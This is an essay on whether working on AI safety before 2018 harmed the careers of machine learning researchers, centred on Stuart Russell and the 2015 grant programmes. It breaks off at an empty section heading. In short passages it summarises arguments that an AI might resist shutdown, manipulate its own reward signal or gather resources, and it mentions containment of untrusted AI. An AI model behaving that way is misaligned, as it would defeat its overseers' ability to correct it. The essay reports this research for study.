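# Careers of machine learning researchers who took up AI safety before 2018

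## The question, the researchers and the kinds of professional cost

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems that do not do what people intend. AI alignment, one part of it, aims to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Much of the early work was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system able to do practically any cognitive task a person can, and about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Before 2018, few machine learning researchers worked on any of this. Most of their colleagues thought the subject was premature, and some thought it was silly.

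The stigma explanation holds that few machine learning researchers took up AI safety before 2018 because association with it would have damaged their reputations and careers. Any such harm should have fallen first on the researchers who took it up anyway, so their careers are the obvious place to check the explanation. These researchers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; several professors who accepted early safety grants; a number of PhD students; and the first safety researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI.

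### Machine learning from 2012 to 2017

AI research has a history of overpromising, followed by "AI winters" in which money and interest dried up. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described how researchers responded to the early disappointments by working on pieces of the problem, such as vision or speech, instead of trying to build a whole mind. The pieces were hard enough to fill a career, and questions about what would follow from success came to seem "distant, even silly". After the main professional society for AI elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president in 2007, he gathered researchers at Asilomar, in California, to discuss such questions. Most were sceptical. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who co-organised the panel on long-term consequences, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to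 happen". David McAllester, who headed the panel, was less comfortable and would not say that the field was 99 per cent certain to be safe for fifty years.

The technology changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto entered a program now called AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising the contents of photographs. AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, while its rivals relied on methods that experts had refined by hand. According to NVIDIA's *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, Krizhevsky trained it on a million images in several days, using two graphics processors, and it won. Baidu, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were the first companies to adopt the technique. By late 2015, as Khatchadourian reported, Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent on a common ImageNet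 test, against about 5 per cent for people. In January 2016 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned, unveiled AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion at the board game Go five games to none. Two weeks earlier, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist, according to Metz (2018) in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

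These advances gave young researchers who were considering safety more reason to work on it, because powerful AI now looked less remote. But they also made ordinary machine learning the most exciting area of computer science, so anyone who left it for a speculative subject gave up more than they would have in 2010.

### "Superintelligence" and the public dismissals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, in the middle of this boom. Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself might quickly far exceed human intellect, and that even a harmless goal, such as winning a game, could lead it to gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. He did not claim that this was close. The book became a best-seller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as important. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage,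 2015) reviewed it for *Futures*, an academic journal outside computer science. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) gave it more credit than any other book for moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

AI researchers were slower to make that move than philosophers or investors. Khatchadourian observed that the people who saw no problem tended to be those who worked in AI.

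Andrew Ng made the most quotable objection. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought either might become a real problem in hundreds of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), a post of 27 February, links to the interview, and the full text survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The better-known version comes from a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, where Ng said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as reported by Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots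 Will Take Your Job*. The change matters a little, because in 2015 Ng was explaining how he chose his own research problems, and by 2016 he was joking about anyone who worried. He added at the conference that he did not object to committees on the subject, so long as he did not have to sit on one.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, was more persistent. In May 2015 Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted his view that the dystopian picture of AI wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy, and Khatchadourian reported that he called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". In 2016 Etzioni argued against Bostrom's book in MIT Technology Review. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, accused him of an ad hominem attack.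 Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologized only for quoting an anonymous fellow of the AI society who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Etzioni used the phrase "very much a fringe argument" slightly later, in March 2018, at Amazon's private conference in Palm Springs, and Metz published it that June. Speaking after a bad-tempered debate between the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the writer Sam Harris, Etzioni told Harris that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea that one should start worrying about superintelligence was fringe.

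These remarks are good evidence that the subject had low standing, but much weaker evidence that anyone in machine learning suffered for working on it, because the targets were nearly all outsiders: Musk, Stephen Hawking, Harris and Bostrom. The sceptics also differed among themselves. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes Ng from LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who thought advanced AI was far off but approved of some people studying its long-term safety. When Khatchadourian pressed Etzioni, he would not rule out that he was wrong.

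Still, insiders heard what their seniors said about outsiders, and the press often told them who counted as an outsider. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) described "genuine" AI researchers as people who did not worry about superintelligence. The same magazine's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) placed those who did worry "in the extreme minority", and reported that the organisers of a January 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico had kept reporters away so that researchers could speak without attribution. This suggests that the organisers expected some guests to be more candid in private, though many workshops have such a rule.

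### Who counts as an early entrant

The careers that bear on the stigma explanation are those of people with training in machine learning or AI who did safety research, or publicly backed it, before 2018. That leaves out Bostrom and independent theorists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. Both mattered a great deal to the subject's history, but neither had a reputation among machine learning researchers to lose or needed those researchers to accept his papers or hire him.

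Etzioni relied on the same distinction when he said that Musk's allies were not the people working on AI. By 2018 this was no longer quite right, because DeepMind and OpenAI both had research groups devoted to AI safety, as Metz noted in the same article.

"Publicly backed" is a loose criterion that covers people who took very different risks. A tenured professor who signs a statement in favour of safety research risks some of their reputation, while a second-year PhD student who chooses it as a thesis topic risks several years of work and their first job after the PhD.

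### Two versions of the stigma explanation

Bostrom gave an early version of the explanation when he told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the topic, and that serious work was scarce largely because academics "don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things". His explanation needs checking because it concerns other people's motives, and he was a philosopher who had reason to want more of them to join him. It also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other.

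- **The strong version** is that the field in fact penalised those who entered. They lost papers, grants or posts that they would otherwise have had.
- **The weak version** is that researchers feared a penalty and stayed out. The fear may have been mistaken.

If early entrants did well, that counts heavily against the strong version but only lightly against the weak one, because a field's reputation can keep people out for years even if those who enter it do well. The best evidence on the weak version comes from people who considered safety research and declined it. Surveys of researchers' opinions help only if they ask about motives as well as beliefs.

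A simpler alternative to both versions is that researchers stayed away because they thought the work was not worth doing. Ng said as much. Someone who believes that a problem is centuries away, and that nobody can make progress on it now, has reason to avoid it without fearing what colleagues think. In practice the motives mix, because a student who hears every senior person call a topic premature may come to believe it, and be unable to say later how much of the belief came from argument and how much from deference. The two explanations differ for researchers who privately think the problem is important but avoid it anyway. Stigma can explain their behaviour and honest disagreement cannot, though better pay elsewhere or a lack of tractable projects might also explain it.

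### The costs to look for

Ridicule is the easiest penalty to inflict and the easiest to find evidence of, because people remember it. On its own it is a social cost, meaning mockery, dismissal or awkwardness from colleagues that does not affect jobs, money or publication. A career cost is a measurable professional loss. Reviewers may reject papers, funders may refuse grants, a supervisor may turn away or stop supervising a student interested in AI safety, or a job search may fail. A researcher may also forgo pay, for example by working at a small charity when a technology company would have paid more.

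Each of these can have causes unrelated to colleagues' opinion of AI safety. Leading conferences reject most papers, and most applicants for faculty posts are turned down, so a rejection is evidence that the field penalized safety work only if something suggests the topic was the reason: a reviewer's comment, a remark by a hiring committee, or the same author's greater success with other subjects. A person who accepts lower pay to do work they think important bears a real cost, but colleagues' contempt need not have caused it, any more than it need explain why a doctor takes a lower salary at a charity.

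An institutional shelter is any arrangement that keeps colleagues' low opinion from harming a researcher's career. Examples are tenure, a sympathetic supervisor, a private employer that wants the work, and a donor dedicated to the subject.

### Four predictions

If the stigma explanation is right, the early careers should show four things:

1. Entrants suffer career costs, and not only social ones.
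2. Entrants come mostly from protected positions.
3. Entrants describe their work in safer terms than their motives would suggest, speaking of robustness or reliability where they have extinction in mind.
4. Entry rises when the subject's status rises.

Only evidence of career costs would directly test the strong version. The other three patterns would also fit the weak version, and each could have another cause.

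Tenure protects professors, so they are freer than students to pursue odd ideas. A surplus of them among the entrants would therefore show that the subject was risky, as all speculative research is, but not that it was disreputable. A steady flow of students, who lack that protection, would be stronger evidence, and it would count against the explanation.

Wording can also be ambiguous about motive. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post from June 2018, warned that machine learning researchers were "very likely to scoff" at philosophers who called their science dangerous, and recommended grounding safety in concrete problems that people could develop and test now. The warning is about reception, but the recommendation is also ordinary scientific good sense, and a researcher might follow it without thinking of colleagues at all. A gap between what someone wrote in papers and what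 the same person said elsewhere at the time would distinguish the two motives.

The link between status and entry is probably the hardest to interpret, because the field's status rose alongside other things that could have drawn researchers in. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the subject as close to transhumanism, the movement for remaking human beings through technology, until 2012, and dates its "mainstreaming" from 2013. In 2015 OpenAI was founded and an open letter called for research on beneficial AI. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine learning researchers problems stated in their own vocabulary. Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI. By 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Metz that one could now discuss AI risk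 "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". But a researcher who entered in 2016 had not only more respectability than one who entered in 2012 but also more money, more jobs, better-defined problems, and, in AlphaGo, a reason to reconsider how soon advanced AI might arrive. An increase in entry alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

### Survivorship bias

Only the early entrants who stayed and became known are easy to find. Judging the career risk from them alone creates survivorship bias, which can badly distort the estimate in groups this small.

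Suppose that 20 machine learning researchers take up AI safety in 2014, ten with institutional shelter and ten without. One of the sheltered researchers and six of the others suffer professional costs and leave research. Of the 13 who remain, two also suffer a professional cost but recover from it. Someone who interviews those 13 ten years later will find that 2 in 13, or 15 per cent, suffered a professional cost, when the true figure is 9 in 20, or 45 per cent.

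The bias can also make the field look worse. Nine of the 13 survivors (69 per cent) had shelter, compared with half of those who entered. The interviewer would therefore conclude that safety research drew mainly on people with shelter, and would count this in favour of the stigma explanation. But people without shelter had entered in equal numbers, and more of them could no longer be found. If another 30 researchers had considered the subject in 2014 and decided against it for fear of the consequences, neither calculation would include them, although they would be the only evidence for the weak version.

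A partial remedy is to start from lists made at the time, such as the recipients of an early grant programme or the researchers named on an early paper, and to follow everyone on them, including the obscure. This still misses the people who never entered the field. Hindsight also remains a problem. Nobody choosing a thesis topic in 2013 could have counted on the large sums and famous employers that safety research later attracted, so a career that turned out well may still have been a bad bet when the researcher chose it.

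## Stuart Russell: a tenured professor who spoke out

Of the AI researchers who took up safety before 2018, Stuart Russell probably had the most secure career. He joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 1986, after a physics degree at Oxford and a PhD at Stanford. According to CHAI's *Our People*, the staff page of the research centre he founded, he has chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences and holds an endowed professorship, the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers, and published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities have used the book. When he began to warn about AI in 2013, he also held a visiting post in Paris, the Chaire Blaise Pascal (2012–2014, according to Munk Debates' *Stuart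 Russell*).

### From a textbook section to a public campaign

Russell's worry was much older than the campaign. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, he traces it to a campus novel by David Lodge. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The critics have no answer, because they have been more interested in beating one another than in being right. Russell, newly arrived at Berkeley, thought someone could similarly ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. He and Norvig titled the last section of their textbook "What If We Do Succeed?", though it came to no firm conclusion.

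In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of the field did not care to discuss the long-term effects of major advances in AI. He described the workshop to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its notes as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

After the workshop he let the matter rest, at least in public, for well over a decade. His job was secure for most of that time, so the delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that security is what frees people to speak. He told GiveWell that progress had accelerated in many parts of AI, which made the case for putting the question off weaker than it had been five or ten years before. In 2013, by his own account, the people worrying about superhuman AI were still mostly outsiders, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had not yet appeared, so he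 does not seem to have been waiting for respectable company.

He started with his own profession, organizing and chairing a panel in August 2013 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing, one of the field's main meetings. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car; Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, a blog post from the same month, Bryson (2013) recalled about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. The panellists argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats, and Thrun was extremely optimistic. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to think ahead as biologists had when they petitioned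 against biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists.

The session was on a Friday afternoon, after the contributed talks had ended, and several of the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall filled completely, and was fuller than for many of the plenary lectures. Some people may have come for Thrun, and attending a panel doesn't commit anyone to anything. But the report was written within weeks by someone who was in the room, and she describes an audience that was neither hostile nor bored.

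In November 2013 he tried the argument on a lay audience, mostly retired, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, immortality and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last", and that it might bring about several of the others. He then asked how people would react if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

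National Public Radio called Russell in April 2014 for a comment on *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. That month he also published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives its title as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines". In the Independent's version, Hawking, Russell and colleagues told readers to ask what they could do now to improve the chances of gaining AI's benefits and avoiding its risks. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on CSER's advisory board (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

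By 2015, journalists were seeking Russell out for interviews about AI. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015) introduced him as one researcher "now speaking up". Quanta Magazine interviewed him for *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) at a meeting of the American Physical Society, where he had flown in for less than a day to give a standing-room-only lecture. According to Quanta, he drafted the open letter of January 2015 and was the first to sign it. Thousands of others then signed, including leading AI researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

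The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which was much milder than what Russell had said in Dulwich fourteen months earlier. He had already issued the blunter warning in public, under his own name and beside Hawking's, so he had nothing left to conceal, although a letter worded by entrants to the field to reassure nervous colleagues would look similar. The wording also had to be acceptable to thousands of signatories.

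### A research programme in the field's own terms

In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and three years later *Human Compatible* explained the thinking behind it. The book criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave things out, and a more capable machine will do more damage to whatever was left out. As Bostrom had described, the machine would also have a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

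Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain what people want and must find out, partly by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a score and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning, one technique for learning what people want, starts from a person's behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be trying to raise. A household robot that sees its owner get up and grind coffee beans should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning. A machine that is uncertain what people want has reason to ask before doing anything drastic and to accept being switched off. Its owner would presumably switch it off only to prevent some harm, and the machine aims to avoid harm even when it does not know what would count as harm.

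Russell applied the same idea to everyday machine learning in a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, using image recognition as his example. Engineers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google learned that they are not when its software labelled a human being as a gorilla. With about 20,000 visual categories, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is. A classifier that was uncertain about this would sometimes decline to answer, or ask.

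All this made Russell's move into safety easier than it was for a student who gave up an ordinary thesis for a speculative subject. He had spent his career on rational decision-making and could treat the safety problem as a flaw in how his own field defined its goal, which gave him problems to formalise and papers to write.

### How other AI researchers responded

Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge in 2015, and its announcement acknowledged that "some in the mainstream AI community" dismissed concerns about AI's risks (Krakovna, 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). In Scientific American, Russell objected that some AI researchers had dismissed the problem. His fullest account of their arguments is *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article based on a chapter of his book.

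Russell thought several of the arguments for dismissing the risk, which he had read in articles or heard at conferences, were so poor that they hardly deserved an answer. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so by induction none will. The most common reply was that people could always switch the machine off. AI100, a long-running study of AI, stated in a report on life in 2030 that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell believed this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly taken this view, and compared it to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

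Russell suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. That would be close to stigma, but he was guessing at his critics' motives, and some of them gave reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell answered that the machine might understand this but have no objective that gave it a reason to care. This was ordinary academic argument. Nobody in the article attacks Russell himself, and the charge of Luddism that he quotes from Etzioni was aimed at Musk and Hawking. He also doesn't complain there of losing a grant, having a paper rejected or seeing a student go elsewhere. When the Carnegie Council's interviewer suggested that his proposals must have caused some tension, he mentioned only a "natural resistance to change" and said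 he had yet to hear a coherent objection.

In his 2016 article arguing against Bostrom, Etzioni relied on a survey of experts, many of whom had put superintelligence more than 25 years away. He described anything that distant as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not regard it as a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that this reasoning would class Russell and Bostrom as unworried, though both were worried. They added that the same answers could have produced the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. Etzioni had thus given weight to Russell's standing as an expert while ignoring what he had been saying for three years.

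David Krueger, who was entering deep learning at the time, remembers people in his part of the field being more dismissive. They wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term, short for "good old-fashioned AI", refers to the approaches that came before machine learning, and it implied that he had nothing useful to tell people who worked on neural networks. The label was wrong. CHAI lists machine learning first among his research topics, followed by probabilistic reasoning, and inverse reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning. But he was not a deep learning researcher, and he doubted that deep learning would be enough. In 2020 he was still telling the Carnegie Council that existing technology would not exceed human intelligence until someone solved several large open problems, such as how to combine learning with knowledge. In the same interview he contrasted the "mainstream"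 AI community with the neural network community, so each group could see the other as somewhat peripheral.

This makes the GOFAI story hard to use as evidence of stigma. Deep learning researchers might have dismissed Russell's opinions on computer vision too. But the label let them dismiss his warning without thinking about it, and they may have been quicker to use it because the warning was unwelcome. Krueger's account is one person's memory, recorded many years later, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

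### The Luddite Award

The closest thing to a public penalty came from outside the field. In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster technological progress, invited Russell to a panel on whether superintelligent computers were a threat. Its speaker page, *Stuart J. Russell*, respectfully described him as a fellow and former Executive Council member of AAAI. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed at the panel that safety work should start now. But he warned that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that halted progress. A researcher who believed this would have had a financial reason to want colleagues like Russell to keep quiet.

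Six months later ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which recognizes the year's worst anti-technology ideas. The first nominees were "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and the second were advocates of a ban on killer robots. Russell belonged to both groups. ITIF's press release named Musk and Hawking as examples of the alarmists.

Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They wrote that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They accused Atkinson of wanting researchers to hide possible dangers for fear of losing money, and pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up.

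The alarmists won the Luddite Award in January 2016 with 27 per cent of a public vote. The announcement by ITIF (2016) again named Musk and Hawking and left Russell out, and Atkinson said that of course neither man was personally a Luddite. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* counted the signatories of the open letter among the winners, which would make Russell one of thousands. No body of AI researchers was involved in the award. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on the blog of ACM Ubiquity, a magazine published by the main society for computer scientists, called the whole exercise "dumb". At most, the award did Russell some social harm, and that harm hardly came from colleagues.

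### Money, posts and honours after 2013

In early 2014 Russell told GiveWell that funding for safety research from the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was "conceivable but unlikely" until someone had built a technical framework for the subject. He was commenting on the immaturity of the work, not its reputation. Private money arrived first, and he had helped to bring it in. By July 2015 he was both a board member and a grant recipient of the Future of Life Institute, the charity that distributed Musk's donation for safety research, according to Krakovna (2015), *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*. He was therefore partly protected by an arrangement he had helped set up. His new centre soon had its own donors and students.

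The posts and honours since then make a long list:

- 2016: he became the founding director of CHAI, whose main purpose TIME gives as ensuring "that AI systems are beneficial to humans".
- 2021: he received the OBE from Queen Elizabeth and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a Cambridge biography.
- 2022: Berkeley's new Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public took him as its first director, as CHAI records. In the same year he became a Senior Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.
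- 2025: AAAI gave him its award for AI that benefits humanity, worth $25,000. Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a citation that praises "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety".
- 2025, probably: the US National Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society both elected him. The date comes from Prometheus Root's *Stuart Russell*, a weaker source than the others. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the Academy included safety among the contributions it was recognising.

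Russell has also won two major research prizes, the IJCAI Research Excellence Award and the ACM Allen Newell Award, according to his Bennett School biography, which does not give the years. In 2026 he is still at Berkeley, where he is a Distinguished Professor, holds the same endowed chair and directs both centres. He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which planned its second annual meeting for February 2026 in Paris. In an interview shortly before the meeting, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said that the threat "feels quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier, when he had compared his concern to how he felt about climate change.

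The AAAI award is the most striking item, because it was explicitly for safety and came from the society whose Asilomar panel had been mostly sceptical. But an award from 2025 is weak evidence of the mood in 2014. By 2025 the success of large language models had changed many minds, and a society may honour someone for being early even if it was not kind to him at the time. The years that matter for the stigma explanation are roughly 2013 to 2018, when Russell gained a grant, a research centre and many invitations.

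Russell might have gained more if he had stayed quiet, since there would be no record of honours he missed. The National Academy seems to have elected him about thirty years after the textbook appeared, but academies elect many people late, and nothing suggests that his views on AI delayed his election.

### What tenure protected and what reputation protected

Because Russell had tenure, Berkeley could not easily have dismissed him for saying that his field might end human history, and he could change his research topic without asking permission. But tenure does not guarantee funding, students or an audience, and it does not help a professor publish a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking. A little-known tenured professor who made the same speeches in 2013 would have kept a salary but might have lost nearly everything else.

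Russell relied on his reputation for those things. It let him convene a panel that included a former AAAI president at a leading conference, and made him difficult to dismiss as ignorant, the usual complaint about people raising the alarm. Judea Pearl, a celebrated AI researcher, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert", and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* described him as one of the field's foremost academics since the late 1980s, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". His reputation protected him least among deep learning researchers, who had built their success on ideas that were not his and owed him less deference.

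Russell's position was so secure that his case could provide strong evidence for the stigma explanation but only weak evidence against it. If he had lost his funding or his students after 2013, that would have strongly suggested that the field punished people for working on safety. He kept both, but that was likely whether or not the field was punitive. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a professor in his position had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding any harm to his career in a tolerant field and an 80 per cent chance in a punitive one. Someone who thought the two kinds of field equally likely should respond to Russell's outcome by lowering the probability of a punitive field from 50 per cent to about 46. If the corresponding chances for a PhD student were 85 and 40 per cent, the same outcome would lower it to 32.

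### Discounted warnings

One could argue in reply that Russell did lose something by speaking out, namely influence. A scientist who believes that something is possibly the most important question facing humanity presumably cares less about medals than about whether colleagues change what they do, and for years most of them didn't. In the 2019 article he wrote that, as far as he knew, the serious debate he had hoped for among "the great minds of today" had not yet begun. He also failed to win over AAAI, a society on whose council he had served, on autonomous weapons, a separate cause he had taken up in 2013. He told the Carnegie Council that he and others had spent years asking AAAI for a policy position and had found it very difficult to get it to take any step at all. "At the end of March," he told TIME in 2023, returning to his joke about the aliens and the unanswered email, "humanity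 returned to the office." He thought that governments became receptive only that spring, after he and more than 30,000 others had signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, had signed his letter in 2015, so he did have influence. Some of those who discounted the warning, including Brooks, also gave reasons for disagreeing with it.

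Either way, losing influence is not the same as harming one's career, so it neither supports nor weakens the strong version of the stigma explanation. It matters more to the weak version, in which fear kept people out. A graduate student who heard lab-mates dismiss Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, might well have expected worse treatment for a beginner. Krueger was in that position, but he went into AI safety anyway and has said that Russell's decision to speak out gave him hope.

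## Professors who accepted safety grants between 2015 and 2017

Few AI researchers had Russell's standing, so a larger group better shows how the field treated people who joined him. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects for grants, mostly with Elon Musk's money, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy made bigger grants to a few well-known machine learning professors. Both funders named their recipients at the time, which limits survivorship bias, but the lists leave out the roughly 260 applicants FLI rejected.

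### The open letter and the research priorities

The grants grew out of the open letter that Russell drafted. The letter had just over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015, according to CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 8,000 by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the text and the best-known names. Tom Dietterich signed as president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi as president of IJCAI. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. So did Oren Etzioni, who called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex" that same year.

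Etzioni could sign the letter because it called for very little. Its only explanation of "robust and beneficial" is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its strongest warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls", and its only hint of the distant future is the name of the AAAI panel that had met at Asilomar.

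The document attached to the letter went further, but took its time. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
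- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The second half applied the same four headings to systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that a "non-negligible" probability of such systems was enough to justify a modest investment, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They did not claim that such systems were likely. They discussed machines that manipulate their own reward signals or avoid being switched off, and "containers" for untrusted AI systems. They covered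 superintelligence last, introducing it with a quote from the Asilomar panel, which had been sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" but had still wanted more research.

The authors included the alarming material, but put it where a hurried reader might not reach it. Their conclusion also shows that the agenda had met some hostility. Critics had called it "anti-AI", and the authors wrote that they "vigorously contest this characterization". AAAI still published the article in its own *AI Magazine*, and in December 2015 it also printed the letter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). AAAI was hardly a neutral judge, because its president was one of the ten people named on the letter, but its members had elected him.

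### The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants

Four days after the letter appeared, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a grants programme, most of it for technical research. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the researchers' agreement moved Musk to donate. Kumar quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter was worded more mildly than that, which had attracted the signatures.

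On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced the 37 winning teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, and said it planned to award about $7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per project. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000.

Many of the winners were not machine learning researchers. The money also paid for studies of tax policy and legal liability, a summer programme for gifted teenagers and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the computer scientists included some of the most senior people in AI. Dietterich and Rossi won grants while presidents of their organisations. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past president of AAAI, also won one.

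Veloso and Dietterich discussed the programme on national radio with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). In a statement to Etopia News (2015), Dietterich welcomed the grants on behalf of AAAI, many of whose members had received them, and encouraged other funding agencies to join in. He also complained that a CNET article about the grants was spreading misleading ideas about how AI compared with human intelligence.

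### Open Philanthropy's grants to established professors

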